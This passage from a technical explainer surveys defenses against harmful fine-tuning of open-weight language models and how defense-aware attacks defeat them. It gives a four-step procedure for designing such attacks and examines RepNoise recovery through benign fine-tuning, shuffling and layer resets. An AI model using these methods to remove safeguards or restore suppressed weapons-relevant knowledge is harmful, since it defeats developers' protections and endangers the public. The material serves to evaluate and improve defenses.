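# Defense-aware attacks on safeguards against harmful fine-tuning

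## Background: the defenses and the attacker who knows them

Before releasing a large language model, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to decline requests for things like weapons instructions. Harmful fine-tuning is later training that reverses this. An attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the resulting model complies with such requests in general or regains dangerous knowledge the developer had suppressed. Since 2023, researchers have proposed defenses that change a model before release and are meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail or ruin the attacker's copy of the model.

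Researchers test a defense against harmful fine-tuning by attacking it. A fixed attack is a standard fine-tuning run that ignores the defense. In a defense-aware attack, or adaptive attack, the attacker uses what they know of the defense to choose the data, objective, optimizer or weight changes. The difference matters because a defense can stop the fixed attack and still fail against someone who has read the paper describing it.

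### Why a few training steps are enough

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less data and money than the safety training that created them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, whereas safety training for such models takes thousands or millions. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and spent less than 20 US cents. The retrained model followed nearly any harmful instruction, including ones that were not in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it also weakened the safeguards, though less.

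The most directly measured explanation is that safety training changes rather little of what the model does. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the pretrained base models they were built from, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), on harmful answers. The two differ sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful instructions. Such an opening can prevent most harmful replies even without safety training. When the researchers forced the base model to begin its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

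So an attacker only needs to change those first few tokens. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question–answer pairs and found that the prediction error and its gradient were largest on the opening tokens, where the model then changed most. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests largely keeps its ability to help with them, so much of what an attacker seems to teach it through fine-tuning was already there. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) points to earlier probing studies in which safety training displaced harmful capabilities without replacing them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) likewise stresses that pretrained models already encode a good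 deal of harmful knowledge across many domains.

Two papers from 2026 analyze this fragility mathematically. One, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), places safety behavior in a small set of directions in weight space where the loss curves sharply. Moving a distance $d$ along those directions reduces safety at least in proportion to $\lambda d^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature among them. Fine-tuning on a harmless task such as math problems starts out roughly at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into them. The distance traveled along them grows like $\gamma t^2$ with training time $t$, where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the bend. The loss of safety therefore grows like $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$ early in training, so safety hardly changes for a while and then drops suddenly. The derivation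 idealizes the released model as exactly optimal for its safety goals, and it mainly explains accidental losses of safety. An attacker with harmful data doesn't need the slow bend, because the gradient of that data works against refusals from the first step.

The account in Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, applies to attackers more directly. They define an alignment score, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and derive how one step of fine-tuning changes it. The change has a factor $\pi^+\pi^-$, the current probabilities of an acceptable and an unacceptable answer, which multiplies the sum of two forces. In the simplest case these are

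$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_j(\tilde\pi_j^-)^2,\qquad F_{\text{drive}}=\langle\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-,\,p\rangle .$$

Here $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the model's next-token distributions given that the answer will turn out acceptable or unacceptable, and $p$ is the distribution in the fine-tuning data. The driving force is the pull of the data. The rebound force depends only on the model and pushes it away from its current state. This force is stronger when that state is more settled, and stronger still when the distribution is narrow, because sums of squares are large when probability is concentrated on a few tokens. A model that answers nearly every harmful request with the same couple of opening phrases must be close to the worst case. The factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ peaks when the model is undecided, which would make an attack start slowly, speed up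 in the middle and slow down at the end. The Llama-2-7B-Chat figures above follow this pattern, but the match is a loose one across two papers and doesn't test the theory. The theory also assumes that training examples influence one another in a roughly stable way throughout training.

### Who controls the training

Harmful fine-tuning happens in two settings. In the first, a fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training and the user supplies only data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that the provider controls the algorithm and hyperparameters and may filter or alter the user's data. When Qi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's service in 2023, they could adjust only one training setting, the number of passes over the data.

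In the open-weight setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and controls all later training, so defenses that require the provider to control fine-tuning don't work. For example, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed a training objective that limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response. This can help a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself, but an attacker with the weights will train with a different objective.

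The defender first trains the model, perhaps against simulated attackers, and releases fixed weights $\theta_{\text{def}}$. The attacker then takes those weights and chooses the data, loss, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and training duration, and the defender cannot respond. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Few Steps Further* that a defender cannot rely on out-training the attacker, because the attacker decides how long to train after the defense is final.

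The attacker has a limited attack budget of training steps, data, compute and search effort. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with reasonable compute limits, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They sensibly exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. The gap between 500 steps and that level of spending is very wide, and many real attackers would fall within it.

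### What the attacker has to achieve

Two quantities describe the state of a model during an attack. The harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is its average prediction error on harmful answers, meaning answers that do what a harmful request asks. The capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is its average prediction error on ordinary tasks. Lower harmful loss means a more harmful model and lower capability loss a more useful one. The attacker wants both to be low. With a threshold for each, the joint success condition is

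$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\le\tau_h\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\le\tau_c .$$

A model that has lost its fluency fails the second half of this condition even if it complies with every request. Rosati and colleagues instead count an attack as successful once a safety score passes a single threshold set by the defender, and they require the defense to preserve the model's general capability before the attack. Under that rule, a defense would get no credit for ruining the attacked model's capability. The choice of $\tau_c$ depends partly on what the attacker wants, because writing abusive text takes less competence than producing a workable synthesis route.

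Since a loss is only a proxy for behavior, researchers mostly report scores on a few standard measures:

- BeaverTails is a public collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to violent crime, and it supplies both training data for attacks and separate test questions.
- StrongREJECT, in the form that Zloczower and colleagues use, is a judge model that scores each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1.
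- WMDP-Bio is the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity; guessing gets 25%, and a score near that level suggests that the knowledge is out of reach.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, is the usual check on general capability.

BeaverTails and StrongREJECT test whether a model will comply with harmful requests, while WMDP tests what it knows. A model can refuse every harmful request and still score well on WMDP-Bio. The WMDP questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous facts, but not the facts themselves, so a high score is indirect evidence of danger.

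### Two strategies and four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen defenses, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorted them by which half of the joint success condition they are designed to block. An anchoring defense is designed to keep harmful loss high however hard the attacker works to lower it. A self-destruction defense lets harmful loss fall but is designed to make capability loss rise with it, so that the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

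They also sorted the fifteen defenses into four templates by the form of the training loss. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathcal{L}_s+\mathcal{L}_c$, in which $\mathcal{L}_s$ rewards refusals of harmful requests and $\mathcal{L}_c$ rewards good answers to ordinary ones. Each template adds something different to this loss, and each addition reflects assumptions about the attacker.

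#### Robustness to bounded perturbation

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

The defender looks for weights at which the model stays safe under the worst disturbance $\delta$ from some limited set $\Delta$. The disturbance may act on the weights or on the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Vaccine, a defense from 2024, disturbs the activations. It grew out of an observation, described in a survey by Huang and colleagues, that as the share of harmful data in fine-tuning rises, the model's internal representations of safety examples drift further from where alignment had put them. Vaccine therefore trains the model on refusals while adding worst-case noise of bounded size to the activations at every layer, so that the refusals survive some drift.

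The defense assumes that the attacker stays within the bound $\Delta$. The defender trains the model to be safe only within this bound, and an attacker who trains for longer can go beyond it.

#### Removal of harmful information

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

Minimizing this loss raises the harmful loss, which enters with a minus sign, and the added term $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes useful structure from the model's activations on a harmful dataset $\mathcal{D}_h$. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, has these parts: one term keeps performance on harmless text, one makes harmful answers less likely, and one pushes the activations on harmful text toward random noise.

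Rosati and colleagues added the noise term because raising the harmful loss alone only weakens the link between the activations and the harmful output. The activations can still contain all the information about the harmful input, and a short fine-tuning run can restore the link. If the activations look like noise whatever the input, there is in theory nothing to reconnect. The defender assumes that the attack has to start from the purged representation and that rebuilding it takes more steps than the attacker can run. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this openly, defining a viable defense as one that makes an attack require more resources than the attacker has.

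#### A simulated attack

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad\theta'=\mathtt{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$$

Some defenders simulate fine-tuning attacks while training the model and penalize unsafe behavior at the resulting weights $\theta'$. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa and colleagues. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly samples a fine-tuning attack, runs it for a number of steps, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the attacked model scores better on safety. A second loss term preserves the model's behavior on harmless data.

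The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the loss rose sharply over the first few simulated steps but stayed low over the later ones, which shows that training can satisfy such an objective as written without protecting the model for the whole run. Rewarding maximum uncertainty in the model's predictions worked throughout the simulated run. The template still assumes that the real attack will resemble the simulated ones in its loss, optimizer and length.

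Simulated-attack defenses can use either anchoring or self-destruction. TAR uses anchoring. CTRAP, a defense from 2026, has the same mathematical form as TAR but uses self-destruction. It simulates one harmful fine-tuning step, then trains the resulting model to print a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue.

#### Coupling of harm to capability damage

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c,\mathcal{D}_h)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

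The coupling term ties progress on harmful data $\mathcal{D}_h$ to damage on ordinary data $\mathcal{D}_c$. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this with gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on benign data. SEAM adds the cosine similarity $\cos(g_a,g_b)$ to the training loss, and minimizing it turns the two gradients against each other. The effect on an attacker follows from a first-order expansion. A harmful training step of size $\eta$ changes the benign loss to

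$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_a^{\top}g_b ,$$

and if the gradients oppose each other, $g_a^{\top}g_b$ is negative and the benign loss goes up. A further term raises the harmful loss at the start, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way.

Wang and colleagues give their attacker full access to the weights and a free choice of learning rate and optimizer, which is more than many earlier papers allowed. But they fix the loss in advance, so the attacker only minimizes prediction error on harmful data. The trap lies along the direction that training on this loss follows.

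#### The fifteen defenses

The table gives the full classification.

| Defense | Strategy | Template | What the defender does before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Bounded perturbation | Trains refusals under worst-case noise in every layer |
| T-Vaccine | Anchoring | Bounded perturbation | Does the same in selected layers only |
| VAA | Anchoring | Bounded perturbation | Perturbs weights and gives more weight to the safety examples that harmful training erases most easily |
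| SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Bounded perturbation | Unlearns harmful material in a way that tolerates small weight changes |
| LoX | Anchoring | Bounded perturbation | Amplifies the main directions of the safety update, without further training |
| AntiDote | Anchoring | Bounded perturbation | Trains against weight patches that an adversarial network generates |
| RepNoise | Anchoring | Information removal | Pushes activations on harmful text toward noise |
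| KT-IPA | Anchoring | Information removal and simulated attack | Scrambles harmful activations, then trains against sampled attacks |
| Booster | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one harmful step |
| Antibody | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Penalizes the same drop and preserves a generic refusal after the step |
| MLAC | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Keeps harmful loss high along several simulated steps |
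| TAR | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Trains against sampled fine-tuning runs |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Simulated attack | Makes the model collapse after one harmful step |
| SEAM | Self-destruction | Coupling | Opposes harmful and benign gradients |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Coupling | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts |

Some of these classifications are debatable. AntiDote is listed under bounded perturbation, but the adversarial patches it trains against are a kind of simulated attack, and Zloczower and colleagues discuss it as a simulated-attack defense in their text. SEAM also fits the template loosely. The template gives every defense a capability loss, but SEAM has none in that form. Its term for preserving usefulness trains refusals, and ordinary data enter only through the gradient $g_b$.

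Each loss constrains the model only within a radius, at the released weights, along a short simulated path, or in the direction of one gradient. After release, nothing enforces the protection anywhere else. We can't tell from the form of a loss how far the unprotected weights are from the released ones. They may be out of reach for a given budget, and only an attack can settle that. In tests by Zloczower and colleagues, VAA kept one of four models at low harmfulness through three full passes over the attack data.

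### Where adaptive attacks come from

Researchers were designing attacks against specific defenses before chatbots had safety training. The practice comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker finds these changes by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. Many proposed defenses resisted this procedure, which at first seemed to be progress.

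*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients, which left the classifier as easy to fool as before but stopped the gradient from leading to the images that fooled it. Some of these defenses passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. To attack them, the researchers ran the cleaning step as normal when computing the output, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. With this and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly, within the limits set in each defense's original paper.

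The parallel with anchoring is close. A defense that flattens the loss on harmful data around the released weights leaves the attacker with a poor gradient, but that is only weak evidence that no harmful model lies near those weights.

By 2020 nearly all new image defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they took from leading conferences, although almost all had reported adaptive tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering what to change for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and most were plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses,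 and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Athalye and colleagues also noted that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that no attack does. The same asymmetry holds for language models. Attackers who alter a model's weights also have more freedom than those who alter images, because they can change the weights by any amount as long as the model stays capable, while changes to an image must be small.

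### Designing a defense-aware attack

Tramèr and colleagues described how they found their attacks as well as the attacks themselves: they read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the defense might fail, built a loss to exploit it, and tried again when that did not work. Adapted to fine-tuning, the procedure goes like this:

1. Read the defense's objective and work out which term does the protecting.
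2. Name what that term takes for granted about the attacker.
3. Choose an attack that violates the assumption, and change as little else as possible.
4. Compare the result with a fixed attack on the same defended model, and with the same attack on an undefended control, which is the same model without the defense.

SEAM, for example, protects a model with a loss term based on the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients. This design relies on the assumption that the attacker follows the harmful gradient alone. An attacker who minimizes $\mathcal{L}_h+\lambda\mathcal{L}_c$ violates that assumption, because a step that wrecks the model's capability no longer counts as progress. For TAR, the natural targets are the length and the optimizer of the simulated runs. For RepNoise, the natural target is the premise that harmful representations are too hard to rebuild.

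Changing little else keeps the outcome interpretable. If an attacker changes the loss, the data and the learning rate at once and the defense fails, nobody can tell which assumption the defense depended on.

The two comparisons in the last step guard against different errors. The fixed attack checks whether the testers built the defense properly, since a badly built one may fall to an adaptive attack for that reason alone. In an earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues ran this check by repeating each defense's own published attack settings on common data. If a defense holds there but falls to the adaptive attack, it was reproduced properly and then beaten. The undefended control shows how much difference the defense made. A harmfulness score of 0.6 after an attack is hard to interpret without knowing whether the same training would have taken an ordinary model to 0.6 or to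 0.9. The control also helps show whether the defense caused a loss of capability. Long training on harmful answers can damage any model, so if the undefended control degrades as much as the defended one, the damage is not evidence that a self-destruction defense works.

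## Recovering behavior from noised representations

RepNoise is a good first case because Rosati and colleagues specifically attribute its effect to removing information about harmful text from the model. If the noise only hides that information, any training that disturbs the noise may restore the harmful behavior, possibly without harmful data.

### How RepNoise works

The defender needs pairs: a harmful question with a compliant answer, and the same question with a refusal. Rosati and colleagues took 10,000 such pairs, with questions from BeaverTails, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them for one pass, minimizing

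$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}} .$$

The stability term is the prediction error on the refusals, and the ascent term is the prediction error on the harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues compute the ascent term at every layer by applying the model's output layer directly to that layer's activations, so that harmful text becomes unlikely throughout the network.

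The noise term is also computed layer by layer. It penalizes the statistical distance between a layer's activations on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of random Gaussian vectors. A mask leaves out the words of the question, since the model still has to understand a question to refuse it.

The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ tells you about $B$. In a network, the input $X$ determines the activations $Z$, and the output $Y$ depends on the input only through $Z$, so

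$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z).$$

Pure noise would make the right-hand side zero, and later layers cannot restore what $Z$ has lost.

The defense looked strong in the first results. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, fixed attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. The defended model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and its MMLU score fell by only one point. This protection depended on both added terms. Under the strongest of these attacks, the harmfulness score reached 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the ascent term.

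### Why noise may cover without erasing

Rosati and colleagues define removing information in terms of activations and explicitly exclude weights from their definition of representations. But an attacker receives the weights, and there are at least two ways for activations to look like noise while the weights still contain the information.

One is that the noise enters early. Each layer $l$ of a transformer adds its own contribution to a running sum:

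$$z_l=z_{l-1}+f_l(z_{l-1};\theta_l).$$

Suppose the defense changes only the first $k$ layers, so that $z_k$ is useless on harmful text. Every later layer then produces a useless output, but the weights $\theta_{k+1},\theta_{k+2},\dots$ are unchanged and may still turn a well-formed $z_k$ into a harmful answer. The inequality above holds for one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't limit what reaches the later layers once an attacker has changed $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$.

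The noise term measures success by comparing a whole batch of activations with a whole batch of random vectors. A network without internal randomness always maps a given input to the same point, and a batch of these points can look Gaussian even though each one still identifies its input. Similarly, encrypted text looks random, but anyone with the key can read it. Training that finds a way to decode the activations would not have to relearn the information they contain.

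The layer-by-layer tests in the RepNoise paper are relevant to the first possibility. Rosati and colleagues repeated the defense with some layers frozen, then attacked the resulting model. The table shows harmfulness after the attack.

| Layers frozen during the defense | 1,000 examples, rate $3\times10^{-5}$ | 10,000 examples, rate $3\times10^{-5}$ | 1,000 examples, rate $6\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
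| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Undefended model | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The defense fails completely when the earliest layers are frozen, but freezing the last twelve (layers 20–31) barely weakens it. Rosati and colleagues read this as evidence that the defense is deep. The result is equally consistent with a defense that adds noise in the early layers and leaves most of the later computation intact. The table should be read with some caution, because freezing only the final layer gave 0.67 under the 10,000-example attack, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of freezing layers 20–31.

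A second test is less favorable to the removal claim. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activations, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. On the version of RepNoise that resisted attacks best, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 below that of the undefended model, so the probes found almost nothing missing. (That version used $\beta=0.001$, but it is unclear which term this weights, because the paper's main equation attaches $\beta$ to the ascent term and its algorithm attaches it to the noise term.) Probes are weak evidence in both directions, though. These probes tested whether harmful text can be recognized from the model's activations, which is different from whether the model can write it. Deeb and Roger (2024) also point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that linear probes can miss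 knowledge that sits in the weights.

The defense also failed quickly outside the data it had trained on. An attack with 100 BeaverTails examples produced a harmfulness score of 0.06, while the same attack with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests, produced 0.74. If the model had lost the ability to write harmful answers, its score should not depend so much on which dataset the attack used.

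### The same attack, shuffled

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) first re-evaluated RepNoise with almost no change to the original attack. They used the released checkpoint and the same code, data, hyperparameters and harmfulness classifier. The original code fed in the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

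The published scores fell inside the range of the five runs, but at the two higher learning rates the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The worst run matters more here than the average because an attacker can try five times and keep the most harmful result. Rosati and colleagues reported that an attack with 10,000 examples takes 26 minutes. They also reported some fragility in the defense. The strongest attack in their main tests reached 0.75 when the defense used a different seed, and raising the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$ gave 0.74 with the original seed.

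Qi and colleagues then replaced the custom training code with Hugging Face's standard trainer. The attack became more consistent and brought the defended model to the same level as the undefended control. The original code had computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding added to short examples, while the new code computed it only on the answer. This change probably made the attack more efficient, but the new setup also sampled replies differently, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

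The original test set also had a flaw, since 75.3% of its questions appeared in the data for the defense and the attack. With separate sets of 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, the defended and undefended models still performed about the same.

These results show that RepNoise does not reliably stop harmful fine-tuning. They do not establish whether RepNoise removed the harmful information from the model, because a model can learn harmful answers from thousands of examples even if that information was removed.

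### Recovery from harmless data

To separate the two cases, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise checkpoint on harmless data only. They used two sets of 100 examples, training on each separately for 25 passes, or about 50 gradient steps at their batch size. One set gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent and trained it to open its replies affirmatively. The other came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. With either set, the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

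The inference behind benign-only fine-tuning is that data containing nothing about a subject cannot teach it, so any knowledge of the subject that returns after such training must have been in the weights all along. This makes the method a useful test of any claim to have removed something from a model, and researchers still use it. The tests in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) include both further training on harmless reasoning data and retraining on the original bad data.

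There are other explanations for the recovery, and some of them have force.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the model regained willingness and had never lost the relevant knowledge. BeaverTails includes questions like how to pick someone's pocket, which a fluent model can answer from general knowledge once it stops refusing, and obedience training directly targets refusals. This explanation weakens any claim that specific erased facts came back, but it would still mean RepNoise had failed. If the defense had wrecked the model's internal handling of harmful answers, an affirmative opening should have been followed by nonsense.

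"Unrelated" also overstates how different the Alpaca examples are from harmful data. Qi and colleagues picked them by representation matching, which finds the harmless data most likely to break a model's safeguards. Such examples contain no harmful content, but they may move the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. A random 100 examples would have tested removal more cleanly, though an attacker could choose the most effective 100.

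Qi and colleagues also changed the prompts, putting the test questions into the same templates as the fine-tuning data. One template instructs the model to obey without deviation. A template alone raised an early version of TAR's score on WMDP-Bio from chance to above 45%, without any training. The right comparison for the fine-tuned model is therefore the original RepNoise checkpoint under the same template.

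The overlap between test questions and defense data strengthens the result. The harmless examples could not leak any answers, and RepNoise had specifically trained against many of the BeaverTails test questions. Recovery on HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues also reported, is weaker evidence because the defense never covered those questions well.

Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests and drawn the opposite conclusion. Fine-tuning on 52,002 Alpaca examples raised their defended model's score from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, and the undefended model's from 1.02 to 1.68. They counted this as a successful defense because 2.13 is still low. But the defended model's score rose more than the undefended model's, as one would expect if the defense had only hidden the behavior and the training were gradually exposing it.

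### A stricter test, and what a failure to recover means

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids most of these problems. They split a set of facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, chosen so that knowing one group does not help in guessing the other. After the defender has tried to remove both, the attacker retrains the model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$. Retraining on $T$ restores the model's tendency to answer, and to do so in the right format, but it can't supply the facts in $V$. To check this, they ran the procedure on invented birthdays that a model had not been trained on, and accuracy reached 31.2%, a little above guessing.

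They applied the test to a model that the RepNoise researchers supplied, using barely overlapping parts of the defense's own dataset. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. This is better evidence of covering than the benign-only result because it compares the defended model with an undefended control and addresses the question of willingness.

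Related methods fail in the same way. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that RMU, which also perturbs activations on harmful text, loses most of its effect after fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on 1,000 Alpaca examples restored the target knowledge in most of the models tested, across five removal methods. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the possibility that training after pretraining may add shallow circuits that suppress a response only in particular contexts. Unrelated training could easily damage such circuits, which may explain these failures.

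Failing to recover a behavior proves much less than recovering it. In one experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a small model. Fifty steps of training on background text did not bring it back, and its probability never rose above 0.0026. Training on the secret restored it in one to three steps, and a probe could read it from the edited model throughout. Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar gap in their test, which could miss facts that a defense hides separately, each in a different part of the network. Qian and colleagues built a defense much like this, with separate mechanisms suppressing different subsets of the data, and found that relearning one subset recovered less of the others.

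*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a more demanding standard, under which restoring a removed capability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. Keeping the relevant material out of pretraining comes closer to this standard than removing the capability later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined this filtering with suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model with filtering alone did. By comparison, fine-tuning on 100 instructions with no harmful content defeated RepNoise.

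### Resetting or perturbing the noised layers

If the noise is in identifiable layers, an attacker could target those layers directly. The attacker could reinitialize them, which replaces their weights with random values, or perturb them, which adds random noise to the weights but keeps most of what they encode.

Reinitialization discards everything a layer has learned. The mapping that turns harmful text into noise goes, and so does whatever the layer did for grammar, arithmetic and every other ordinary task. Capability loss therefore jumps, and the attacker has to train on ordinary text until it comes down again, or the attack fails the joint success condition. For a set $S$ of reset layers, the attack beats ordinary fine-tuning only if

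$$C_{\text{repair}}(S)+C_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{(S)})<C_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{def}}),$$

where $C_{\text{repair}}$ is the cost of restoring ordinary capability, $\theta^{(S)}$ is the model after reset and repair, and $C_{\text{harm}}$ is the cost of harmful fine-tuning from a given starting point. This favors a defense that sits in a few layers, blocks ordinary fine-tuning well, and leaves the harmful knowledge intact in the other layers.

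RepNoise is a poor target by this measure. The freezing results suggest that an attacker would have to reset at least the first ten layers, and every later layer depends on them. Resetting layers 20–31 would probably make the model easier to repair but would leave the important part of the defense in place. The right-hand side of the inequality is also already small, since ordinary fine-tuning with a standard trainer works.

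Perturbation costs less and does less. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\varepsilon)]\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}H$ is the total curvature of the loss at $\theta$. For capability loss the curvature is normally positive after training, so noise does harm. For harmful loss it could be negative, because the ascent term pushes the weights uphill and may leave them on a local bump. Random noise would then lower the harmful loss by itself. An attacker could estimate both curvatures before spending anything on training. Even so, a random direction is usually much worse than the gradient, so perturbation makes most sense as a first push where the gradient is uninformative, followed by ordinary training. A high learning rate at the start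 does something similar, and the attack called Kick-Settle, covered later, begins that way.

There appears to be no published test of reinitializing the noised layers in RepNoise, so that attack remains a proposal. The closest evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used RepNoise to suppress biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lowered its WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.29. They then tried six kinds of tampering, including pruning (which sets some weights to zero), optimized perturbations of the activations, and fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The best attack brought the score back to 0.65. Fine-tuning attacks were especially effective across the eight removal methods they tested and took at most 16 steps, so an attacker has little reason to reinitialize layers first.

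Any future test of reinitialization will need a control that Rosati and colleagues ran for another purpose. They trained a randomly initialized network on 10,000 harmful answers, and it scored 0.86 for harmfulness, above the 0.74 of the undefended chat model after the same attack. Evidently, a network with no knowledge to recover can still learn to imitate harmful text well enough to score high on the classifier. A fair test would reset the same layers in the defended and undefended models, repair both with the same data, and compare their capability as well as their harmfulness.

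## Stabilizing training against defenses built on simulated attacks

TAR first pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does. Tamirisa and colleagues relied on the later training against simulated attacks to make the safeguard survive fine-tuning, so the first step did not have to do so by itself. An attacker who knows this can look for attacks that differ from the simulated ones. Against TAR, it was enough to start fine-tuning more gently.

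### How TAR works

The main version of TAR is meant to keep a model from using expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. For the biosecurity model, Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to sort biology passages into a forget set of 7,558, which the defended model should no longer be able to predict, and a retain set of 42,426, which it should handle as before.

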